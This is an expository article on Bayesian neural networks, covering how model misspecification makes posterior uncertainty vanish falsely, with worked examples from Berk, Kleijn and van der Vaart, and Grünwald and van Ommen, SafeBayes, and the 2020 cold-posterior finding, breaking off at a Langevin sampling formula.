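# Misspecified models, cold posteriors and falsely vanishing uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks

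## What a Bayesian neural network believes, and what makes its model wrong

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Ordinary training looks for a single setting of the weights that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over all possible settings, so a user can see how much the plausible ones differ. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that people may not question a classifier that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, while high reported uncertainty gives them the chance to step in before a decision.

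The posterior distribution represents uncertainty reliably only if the assumptions behind it fit the process that generated the data. Statisticians have studied what happens when those assumptions fail since the 1960s. The question became pressing for neural networks when Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that artificially sharpening the distribution improves a network's predictions.

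### From prior to prediction

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for a training set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The modeller supplies two things. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a distribution over weights that takes no account of the data, in most work a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to label $y$ on input $x$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

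$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

The sign $\propto$ indicates that the formula omits a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each example contributes one factor, so weight settings that gave the observed labels low probability become less probable relative to settings that gave them higher probability.

To predict the label of a new input, one averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

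$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \theta_k).$$

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a neural network, so the sum on the right approximates it. We draw $K$ settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ from the posterior, run the $K$ resulting networks, and average their outputs. Drawing the samples is the hard part. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods take a random walk through the space of weights, built so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational methods fit a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, to the posterior and sample from that. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the methods that need less computation often give results that differ substantially from the reference posteriors produced by very compute-intensive sampling runs.

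### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the source of the data, and more data can't remove it. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) gives the example of two people who might label the same image differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance of the source. Many functions still fit the data, and more data would narrow them down.

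The usual way to separate the two relies on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. Take the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty and subtract the mean entropy of the individual predictions:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

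The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much we would expect to learn about which weights are right from seeing this input's label. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) traces its use in machine learning to Houlsby and colleagues (2011) and Depeweg and colleagues (2018). We call the remainder posterior disagreement because it is large exactly when the sampled networks make different predictions.

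Two networks and two possible labels are enough to see how it works.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The averaged prediction is the same in the top and middle rows. In the top row, both networks give each label a probability of one half. In the middle row, each network gives a different label a probability close to one, so observing one label would be strong evidence for one network over the other.

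Disagreement has to be about predictions, because the weights can stay uncertain even when the function they compute is known. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network together with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows formally that if the posterior concentrates on weight settings that all compute the same function, the variance of the prediction goes to zero even though the variance of the weights does not.

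Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. Suppose two houses have the same floor area but different prices. The price difference is noise if floor area is the model's only input, but becomes something the model can learn once the address is added. The split is also hard to use in practice. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) cites several studies of active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. In these studies, separating the two parts of the uncertainty did not necessarily lead to better choices than using the total alone.

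### The class of models and the distance to the truth

Each setting of the weights, together with the likelihood, describes one possible source of data. The set of these sources is the learner's model class. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true source, $p^*$. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, define misspecification as the failure of this assumption, which means that even the best member of the class differs from $p^*$.

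"Best" calls for a measure of distance, and the standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution $p$ to a model $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a forecast is scored by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the divergence is the average extra loss from forecasting with $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is not symmetric. If the truth is 50/50 and the forecast is 99/1, the extra loss is about 2.33 bits, because the forecast gave a probability of 1% to an outcome that happens half the time. If the truth is 99/1 and the forecast is 50/50, the extra loss is about 0.92 bits. The best-fitting model is the member of the class with the smallest divergence from the true source, and a posterior tends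 to concentrate on it when the class does not contain the true source.

Definitions of misspecification vary a little. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines a learner as misspecified if its class leaves out the best possible predictor under the chosen loss. When the task is to predict label probabilities under log loss, this is equivalent to Kato and colleagues' definition. Under squared error, the best predictor is only the mean of the outcome, so a model with the right mean but the wrong noise could still count as well specified. Kato and colleagues' stricter definition is more useful for questions about uncertainty, because the model also has to get the noise right.

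### Where a network's model can go wrong

A model can be misspecified because it cannot represent the true function, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Neural networks are far more flexible, and the universal approximation theorem guarantees that some sufficiently large network comes close to any function in a very broad family. But Kato and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find that network, and that the number of hidden units it needs can grow exponentially. Lahlou and colleagues add that a limited computing budget, early stopping and regularization (penalties that keep weights small) all shrink the set of functions a learner can reach. A network that could closely approximate the true function in principle may therefore still behave like a misspecified model.

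In choosing the **likelihood**, the modeller fixes what counts as noise. Kato and colleagues consider a regression whose true noise has heavy tails (large deviations are fairly common), while the model assumes Gaussian noise. Infinite data would not correct this mismatch, because no setting of the weights changes the shape of the assumed noise. They also consider a road that splits in two. A Gaussian over steering directions has a single peak, so when some traffic goes left and some goes right, the best-fitting Gaussian peaks between the lanes.

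The difficulty is different in classification. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, observe that a regression model usually has an adjustable noise variance, whereas the standard classification likelihood has no such parameter. A modeller who knows that many labels are wrong and one who knows that all are right may well use the same network with the same prior and likelihood. If they do, at least one of them will get poor results.

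The likelihood also assumes that examples are independent, since the product in Bayes' rule counts each one as separate evidence. Treating a hundred consecutive frames of one video as a hundred separate photographs makes the posterior much narrower than the information in them warrants.

**The prior.** If a bad prior gives the right function even a tiny positive probability, realizability still holds in the strict sense. Enough data can then make up for the bad prior, but neural networks often have too little. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that classical statistics uses many data points to fit a few parameters, so the data soon outweigh the prior. A modern network often has at least as many weights as examples, so the prior continues to shape the result. Hardly anyone has firm beliefs about individual weights.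 The prior on weights matters because it implies a distribution over functions, which is difficult to read off from a formula.

Using a flat prior, which favours no value over another, does not avoid the problem. George and Xu (2010), in *Bayesian Predictive Density Estimation*, review the simple case of predicting a new observation from a multivariate normal distribution with unknown mean. Averaging over possible means under a flat prior predicts better than plugging in the single best estimate of the mean. But in three or more dimensions, a prior that pulls the estimate towards a chosen centre predicts at least as well as the flat prior for every possible mean, and better for some.

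A fault in any of these three places makes the model misspecified in the broad sense used from here on. Sampling errors are a separate problem because they can make the computed answer wrong even when the model is right.

### Temperature

Researchers often adjust the posterior with a single number, the temperature $T$, a term from statistical physics. In a cold posterior both the likelihood and the prior carry the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1. In a tempered likelihood the prior stays as it was:

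$$p_{\text{cold}}(\theta) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}, \qquad p_{\text{tempered}}(\theta) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)^{1/T}\, p(\theta).$$

At $T = 1$ both are the ordinary Bayes posterior. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution and a higher one flattens it.

Suppose there are only two candidate settings, A and B. The data favour A by 16 to 1, and the prior favours B by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, a probability of 80%. A cold posterior at $T = 1/2$ squares those odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Tempering only the likelihood at the same temperature squares the likelihood ratio to 256 to 1, which the unchanged prior reduces to odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%. Tempering the whole posterior at $T = 2$ lowers the odds to 2 to 1.

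Wenzel and colleagues describe a cold posterior as overcounting the data. At $T = 1/5$, the likelihood is the same as if every example appeared five times. As $T$ approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the single most probable setting of the weights, and the averaging disappears. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, shows that raising a Gaussian prior to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variance by $T$, so a cold posterior combines a tempered likelihood with a narrower prior. Noci and colleagues conclude that using a cold posterior and tempering only the likelihood are practically equivalent in experiments that try many prior variances. The two are not equivalent in an experiment with one fixed variance.

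### Why the untouched posterior should win

Imagine a simulation in which someone draws weights from the prior, generates training data from the likelihood with those weights, and then generates one more label from the same weights. Given the training data, the probability of that new label is the posterior predictive at $T = 1$. This needs no further argument, because the integral above is just the rule for conditional probability applied to the simulation. Call this distribution $p$ and let a forecaster announce some other distribution $q$. The expected log loss is

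$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the forecaster has no influence on the entropy and can bring the divergence to zero only by announcing $p$. Every other forecast, including an average taken at another temperature, does no better and generally does worse. George and Xu state the general result for any given prior.

The blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020) stresses that the guarantee holds only on average over the prior. If the true weights lie near the peak of the posterior, a sharper posterior can predict better even when the model is correct. A low temperature that predicts better on one dataset is therefore a hint of misspecification, and the evidence becomes strong only when the pattern repeats across datasets.

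Simulations support the theory. Aitchison generated data from a known Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that permits exact calculation in regression, and found over 20 runs that $T = 1$ gave the best predictions. To test the effect of a wrong noise assumption, Adlam and colleagues generated 100 points with a noise level of 0.1 and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct prior over functions but three different assumed noise levels. The best temperature was 1 when the assumed level was correct, below 1 when it was ten times too high, and above 1 when it was ten times too low. Because the calculation is exact, faulty sampling cannot explain the shift.

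When the data come from the model's prior and likelihood, the posterior narrows as data accumulate and the sampled networks come to agree. Under suitable conditions the posterior predictive also approaches the true source, so vanishing disagreement is a sign of knowledge. When the model is wrong, the networks can agree and still be mistaken. Lahlou and colleagues divide a learner's ignorance into a part due to limited data and a part due to the limits of its model class, and argue that the spread of the posterior reflects only the first part. In the bottom row of the table, for example, both networks put 99% on the same label, so their disagreement is zero. They are right if the label's true frequency is 99%, but if it is 50%, each is off by 2.33 bits.

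## 1966 to 2017: what Bayesian updating does inside a wrong model

Bayes' rule compares candidate models only with one another. Take two candidates $q_1$ and $q_2$, and independent observations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the true source $p^*$. Each observation adds one term to the logarithm of the odds between them, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches a fixed value:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{q_1(y_i)}{q_2(y_i)} \;\longrightarrow\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q_2) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q_1).$$

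If $q_1$ is closer to the truth by a tenth of a bit, a thousand observations favour it by 100 bits on average, or odds of $2^{100}$ to 1. This average depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so it is the same whether they are 0 and 0.1 bits or 5 and 5.1 bits. A posterior can therefore concentrate on a bad model as firmly as on the true one.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of best-fitting models, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it can contain several equally good fits when the model is wrong. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed division of probability among them. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions under which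 the posterior does shrink to a single point. Exponential models, a family that includes the Gaussian, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes of models that a finite number of parameters can't describe. The posterior still concentrates near the best-fitting models, at a speed that depends on how rich the class is and how much prior probability lies close to the best fit.

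### The width of the posterior

A posterior can concentrate in the right place and still have the wrong width. White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, converges to a well-defined limit even if the model is wrong, but that the standard significance tests are then invalid.

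Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a corresponding result for posteriors. The classical theorem of that name applies to smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, and it states that with enough data the posterior is approximately Gaussian. To see what changes in a wrong model, write $\theta^*$ for the best-fitting parameters and define two matrices, with both averages taken over the true source:

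$$V = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\nabla^2_\theta \log p(y \mid \theta^*)\big], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid \theta^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid \theta^*)^{\top}\big].$$

$V$ is the curvature of the model's average fit, or how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from $\theta^*$. $J$ measures how much single observations differ in the direction and strength with which they pull on the estimate. If $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, then for large $n$

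$$\theta \mid \mathcal{D} \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1}\right), \qquad\qquad \hat\theta \;\approx\; N\!\left(\theta^*,\; \tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}\right).$$

The left side is the posterior, and the right side is the spread the estimate would show across many fresh datasets of the same size. Statisticians call $V^{-1}JV^{-1}$ the sandwich formula because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. In a correct model $J = V$, the two spreads agree, and a 95% posterior interval contains the true parameter in about 95% of datasets. In a wrong model $J$ can be much larger or smaller than $V$, but it does not appear in the posterior, so the posterior's width depends on the variability the model assumes, however variable the data are.

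The theorem requires a unique best-fitting parameter and some curvature in every direction around it. Neural networks don't meet this requirement, because many weight settings compute the same function. The formulas therefore don't literally describe a network's posterior, but a network's likelihood also fixes in advance how much each observation counts.

### A Gaussian fitted to two clusters

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with the model $N(\theta, 1)$, a Gaussian with variance 1 and unknown mean. Suppose half the data come from $N(-3, 1)$ and half from $N(3, 1)$. The true mean is 0 and the true variance is $1 + 3^2 = 10$. The log-likelihood of one observation is $-(y-\theta)^2/2$ plus a constant, so $V = 1$. $J$ is the average of $y^2$, so $J = 10$.

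With a flat prior and 10,000 observations, the posterior for $\theta$ is centred at the sample mean with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The model assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is 10, so the sample mean varies across datasets with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10/10{,}000}$, or about 0.032. A 95% interval extends about 0.02 to each side, which is only 0.62 of that standard deviation, so it contains the best-fitting value in about 46% of datasets. If the true variance were below 1, the interval would be too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that the coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

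The best-fitting model is $N(0, 1)$, which puts 68% of its probability between −1 and 1, where only about 2.3% of the data fall. The table shows the effect of adding data. Posterior disagreement here equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 1/n)$ bits.

| Observations | Posterior s.d. | Real s.d. of the mean | Coverage of 95% interval | Posterior disagreement | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 46% | 0.007 bits | 5.5 bits |
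| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 46% | 0.00007 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0032 | 46% | 0.0000007 bits | 5.5 bits |

The example contains two separate faults. One is the miscalibrated interval, which a statistician can correct by estimating $J$ from the data and widening the interval by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so that it contains zero about 95% of the time. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/10, a temperature of 10, has the same effect. A single power is enough here because there is only one parameter. With several parameters, the mismatch usually differs between directions, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that a single power can't in general correct all of them. Other methods adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood directly.

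Widening the interval corrects the stated uncertainty about $\theta$ but not the other fault, which is the model's prediction. The parameter $\theta$ only sets the centre of a bell curve, and the curve has the wrong shape wherever it is centred. After the correction the model still predicts values near zero, where data are rare, and its standard deviation for the next observation rises only from 1.00005 to 1.0005. More data don't help either, since the extra loss stays at 5.5 bits in every row of the table. The wrong prediction is the more serious fault for neural networks, because their users care about predictions and seldom about individual weights.

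Making a model more flexible helps only with the features of the data that it can then fit. If the variance is also free, the best fit is $N(0, 10)$ and the extra loss falls from 5.5 bits to about 0.67. This model has the correct mean and variance, yet it puts about 25% of its probability within 1 of zero. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give a worse case. A Gaussian with free mean and variance always ends up matching the mean and variance of the data, whatever quantity the user wants to estimate. If that quantity is the probability of a deviation of at least six standard deviations, the Gaussian answer can be too low by a factor of about 14 million. Owhadi and colleagues call the comparison "almost perversely extreme", because a moderate sample from such a source would look obviously non-Gaussian. They think it more plausible that data look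 Gaussian in the middle but have fatter tails, which a reasonable amount of data may not reveal.

### Two bad coins

The Gaussian example had one best-fitting model, and the posterior concentrated on it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a case with two best-fitting models. A learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and gives them equal prior probability. The coin is actually fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong, each with a divergence from the truth of 0.32 bits per toss.

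Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $4^{h-t}$ to 1, so each head beyond the number of tails adds 2 bits of evidence for 0.8.

The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 5. A result one standard deviation above the mean, 55 heads and 45 tails, gives 20 bits of evidence, or odds of about a million to one, for one of two equally bad models over the other. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, happens more than a third of the time.

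More tosses make the problem worse. The standard deviation of the head count grows with the square root of $n$, so after 10,000 tosses an excess of one standard deviation gives 200 bits of evidence. This evidence follows a random walk with no tendency towards either side. It occasionally returns to zero, favouring neither hypothesis, then moves away again, perhaps to the other side. Berk's result allows this sort of behaviour when several models fit equally well. A user who checks at any one moment will usually see near-certainty, with no sign that another thousand tosses might reverse it.

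Before the first toss, the posterior predictive is 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8, which is correct for a fair coin. A typical dataset then moves the prediction close to 0.2 or 0.8, so updating makes a correct forecast wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen connect the example to a conjecture by Yang (2007), who suspected that the same effect explains overconfident posteriors about evolutionary trees.

If the two hypotheses are not exactly tied, the posterior eventually concentrates on the better one. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, making 0.8 the better candidate. After 50 tosses, there is about a 10% chance that the data fail to favour it. If the true probability were 0.8, that chance would be below one in ten thousand. It can therefore take far more data for the posterior to concentrate on the best member of a wrong model than on that of a correct one.

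Letting the class include every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 fixes the coin example. For larger models, filling gaps in the parameter space isn't enough. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a wrong model is guaranteed to concentrate as fast as a correct one only if its class is convex, meaning that the class contains every average of its distributions. The class of Gaussians isn't convex, since an average of two Gaussians can have two peaks. Making Gaussian regression convex would require allowing every mixture of Gaussians as a noise distribution.

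### When the posterior misses the best model

When a class contains many bad models and the posterior concentrates slowly, any of them can receive more probability than the best model. In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007), Peter Grünwald and John Langford constructed a classification problem with infinitely many candidate models where this never stops. They proved that at every sample size the posterior puts most of its probability on some bad model, although the particular model keeps changing. This doesn't contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorems, because those theorems assume substantially stronger conditions than those that suffice for a correct model. But the construction was artificial, so it remained unclear whether the problem would occur in practice.

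Grünwald and van Ommen tested Bayesian updating inside a wrong model using ordinary linear regression. In their simplest experiment, each data point is generated by flipping a fair coin. On heads, $x$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$, and $y$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, $x$ and $y$ are exactly zero. The learner averages over polynomials of degree up to 50, with a prior that favours low degrees. These polynomials include the true function, a flat line at zero. The model's only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. After 100 points, about half of them at the origin, the posterior's average curve overfits the noisy points, though less badly than an unpenalized least-squares fit.

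For the main experiments they replaced the polynomials with 50 or 100 independent Gaussian inputs, of which only the first four matter:

$$y = 0.1\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) + \text{noise}.$$

In the control condition, the noise variance is 1/40 at every point, as the model assumes. In the misspecified condition, half the points are "easy", with all inputs and the output set to zero, and the rest have noise of variance 1/20. The average variance is still 1/40, so the same model fits best in both conditions. That model has four inputs and the true regression function.

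In the control condition, the posterior did well on every measure, and going from 50 to 100 candidate inputs made almost no difference. In the misspecified condition, it gave high probability to models with many irrelevant inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its average squared error was roughly three times that of the best model, and its estimate of that error was too low. It recovered at large sample sizes, but needed much more data with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think this suggests, but does not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a review of methods that choose the model giving the shortest description of the data, adds that even with finitely many submodels, such methods can choose arbitrarily bad ones at fairly large sample sizes before they find the best.

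### Why easy points mislead

Noiseless points lying exactly on the true line encourage overfitting because the model requires the noise variance to be the same at every point. Halving the assumed standard deviation doubles the probability density of a point that lies exactly on the curve, a gain of one bit. With fifty such points the gain is fifty bits. A simple model can't benefit from this, because a small noise level would make the noisy points wildly improbable. A model with fifty adjustable coefficients can bend towards the noisy points, leaving small residuals, and so benefit from assuming little noise.

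Averaging over models makes the effect stronger. The easy points keep every plausible curve close to zero at the origin, so the averaged prediction is narrow there. Elsewhere the curves differ, which makes it wide. The posterior predictive therefore behaves as if the noise varied with $x$, which no single model in the class can represent. Its log loss can be lower than that of the best single model, even if every model in the average is worse than that one. The fair coin was the simplest case, since 0.2 and 0.8 are both wrong but their average is right.

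A theorem by Andrew Barron (1998) limits the log loss of Bayesian prediction even if the model is completely wrong. The total expected log loss exceeds that of the best-fitting model by at most a term that is small for reasonable priors and, in the regression experiments, grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The Bayesian predictions in those experiments still had a squared error well above the best possible. This looked paradoxical at first because, for any single linear model, a log loss close to the best possible implies a squared error close to the best possible. The implication can fail for the posterior predictive, which is an average of models and need not resemble any of them. The results therefore give no reason to abandon standard Bayes if the only goal is a low log loss, but they do if the goal is the right curve or a reliable estimate of the squared error.

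If the averaged prediction has much lower log loss than the best single model, the model may be misspecified. When the data come from the model and prior, the probability that the averaged prediction beats the true model by $K$ units of log loss (in natural logarithms) is at most $e^{-K}$. In one run of the misspecified experiment, the lead over the best single model reached 30 units after about 90 points. If the model and prior were correct, the probability of such a lead would be below one in ten trillion.

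The posteriors in the Gaussian and coin examples had too little disagreement. The regression posterior has plenty, but part of it acts as aleatoric uncertainty because it compensates for noise that the likelihood leaves out. Splitting the uncertainty into noise and ignorance would count that part as ignorance.

Grünwald and van Ommen also tested variations of the set-up. The effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points lay near zero instead of exactly at zero. It also appeared when they used one model with all 50 inputs instead of averaging over submodels. Cross-validation, AIC and BIC also had severe problems when used to choose the number of inputs. One alternative prior made standard Bayes work quite well, until they raised the share of easy points. Fixing the noise variance well above its best-fitting value also helped, as the explanation predicts, because the model could no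 longer gain from a low noise estimate. The experiments show that a mild-looking error in the noise assumption can cause the effect, but Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data produce similar effects needs further study.

### SafeBayes

Grünwald's remedy, SafeBayes, reduces the influence of the likelihood by raising it to a power $\eta = 1/T$, where the temperature $T$ is above 1. This flattens the posterior. Grünwald calls $\eta$ the learning rate. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives standard Bayes, while setting $\eta = 0$ leaves the posterior equal to the prior.

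Jewson reviews an interpretation of Bayes' rule that makes sense of such a power even when no model is true. The posterior is the distribution over parameters that minimizes the sum of its average negative log-likelihood on the data and its divergence from the prior. The learning rate sets the weight of the data in this sum, and a learner who doubts the likelihood has a reason to lower that weight.

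The difficulty is to find the right value. A Bayesian might pick the $\eta$ that gives the data the highest overall probability. This amounts to going through the data in order, predicting each point from those before it, and adding up the log losses of the averaged predictions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ follows the posterior at learning rate $\eta$, given the first $i-1$ points. In the regression problem this method fails. It picks a value close to 1, because the averaged predictions at $\eta = 1$ have a low log loss for the wrong reason. SafeBayes swaps the order of the logarithm and the average:

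$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big].$$

This is the expected loss from predicting with a single model drawn from the posterior. The two scores differ when the plausible models disagree. In the coin example with even odds, the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A randomly drawn hypothesis has a loss of 0.32 bits if it favoured the side that came up and 2.32 bits if it favoured the other, for an average of 1.32. Averaging can't make up for bad models under this score, so a posterior does well only if most of its probability lies on models that are good individually.

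In the main experiments, SafeBayes tried 25 learning rates from 1 down to 1/256 and kept the one with the lowest total. In the polynomial example with 100 points, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4 (a temperature of 2.5), and the fitted curve was close to the flat line. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many points in the misspecified condition as in the control condition to reach the same squared error. This is about the best one could hope for, since half the points in the misspecified condition carry very little information. In the control condition, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

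With a single model of all 50 inputs, however, SafeBayes beat standard Bayes even when the likelihood was correct. Follow-up runs showed that the cause was the prior, whose variance for the coefficients was about a thousand times too large. When the coefficients were drawn from the prior, standard Bayes was at least as good, as the argument in the previous section implies. A flatter likelihood can thus compensate for a prior that is too wide, so an improvement from changing the temperature doesn't by itself show which assumption is wrong.

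Grünwald (2012) proved that SafeBayes concentrates on the best-fitting model under two main conditions. The prior must put enough probability near that model, and the ratio of the probabilities that any two models assign to an outcome must stay below a fixed bound. The guarantee applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the last one. Gaussian regression violates the bound, so the support for the regression results is experimental.

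SafeBayes also aims only to find the best-fitting model in the class, and can't improve on the class. With the fair coin, both hypotheses have the same expected loss, so every learning rate gets the same expected score. In the two-cluster example, a flat prior makes the centre of the posterior independent of $\eta$. Lowering $\eta$ only spreads $\theta$ more widely, which raises the expected loss of a randomly drawn model. The expected score is therefore best at $\eta = 1$, but correct coverage required $\eta = 1/10$. A learning rate that finds good models need not give correct coverage, and Jewson's review lists separate methods for setting it, some of which aim directly at coverage.

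Researchers tested only later whether the inconsistency found in regression also occurs in neural networks. The regression results suggested that a wrong model calls for a temperature above 1, but when Wenzel and colleagues varied the temperature in deep networks in 2020, they got the best predictions at temperatures well below 1.

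## 2020: the finding that neural network posteriors predict better when sharpened

Low temperatures were already common in Bayesian deep learning by 2020. Wenzel and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and found no published case of a Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$. They listed nine papers that used low temperatures. Four sampled from the posterior (Li et al., 2016; Leimkuhler et al., 2019; Heek and Kalchbrenner, 2020; Zhang et al., 2020), and five used variational methods (Zhang et al., 2018; Bae et al., 2018; Sun et al., 2019; Osawa et al., 2019; Ashukha et al., 2020).

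| Work | Method | Temperature or KL weight | Origin, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li 2016 | Sampling | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Programming mistake |
| Leimkuhler 2019 | Sampling | Below 0.001 | |
| Heek and Kalchbrenner 2020 | Sampling | 1/5 | Counted the data five times to allow for augmentation |
| Zhang 2020 | Sampling | $1/\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 0.0045$ | Accident in the original code, which a revision then studied |
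| Zhang 2018 | Variational | 1/2 and 1/10 | |
| Bae 2018 | Variational | Not given | Tuned |
| Sun 2019 | Variational | $1/n$ | |
| Osawa 2019 | Variational | 1/5 and 1/10 | A "data augmentation factor" |
| Ashukha 2020 | Variational | 0.00001 to 0.001 | |

The KL weight in the variational papers is a temperature under another name. These methods look for the simple distribution $q$ that maximizes

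$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. With $\lambda = 1$ the best possible $q$ is the Bayes posterior. Dividing the whole expression by $\lambda$ does not change which $q$ is best, but it multiplies every log-likelihood by $1/\lambda$. Using a KL weight of 1/10 is therefore equivalent to tempering the likelihood with $T = 1/10$, whereas Wenzel and colleagues cooled both the likelihood and the prior in their own experiments.

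### Sampling by noisy training

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a little way downhill. Wenzel and colleagues turned this procedure into a sampler by adding noise. They define an energy that is low where the posterior probability is high,

$$U(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) - \log p(\theta),$$

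and simulate Langevin dynamics, which physicists use to describe a particle that rolls through a landscape while friction slows it and random collisions knock it about. Each step updates a momentum $m$ and then the weights:

$$m \leftarrow (1 - h\gamma)\, m \;-\; h\, \nabla \tilde U(\theta) \;+\; \sqrt{2\gamma h T}\; M^{1/2} R, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + h\, M^{-1} m.$$

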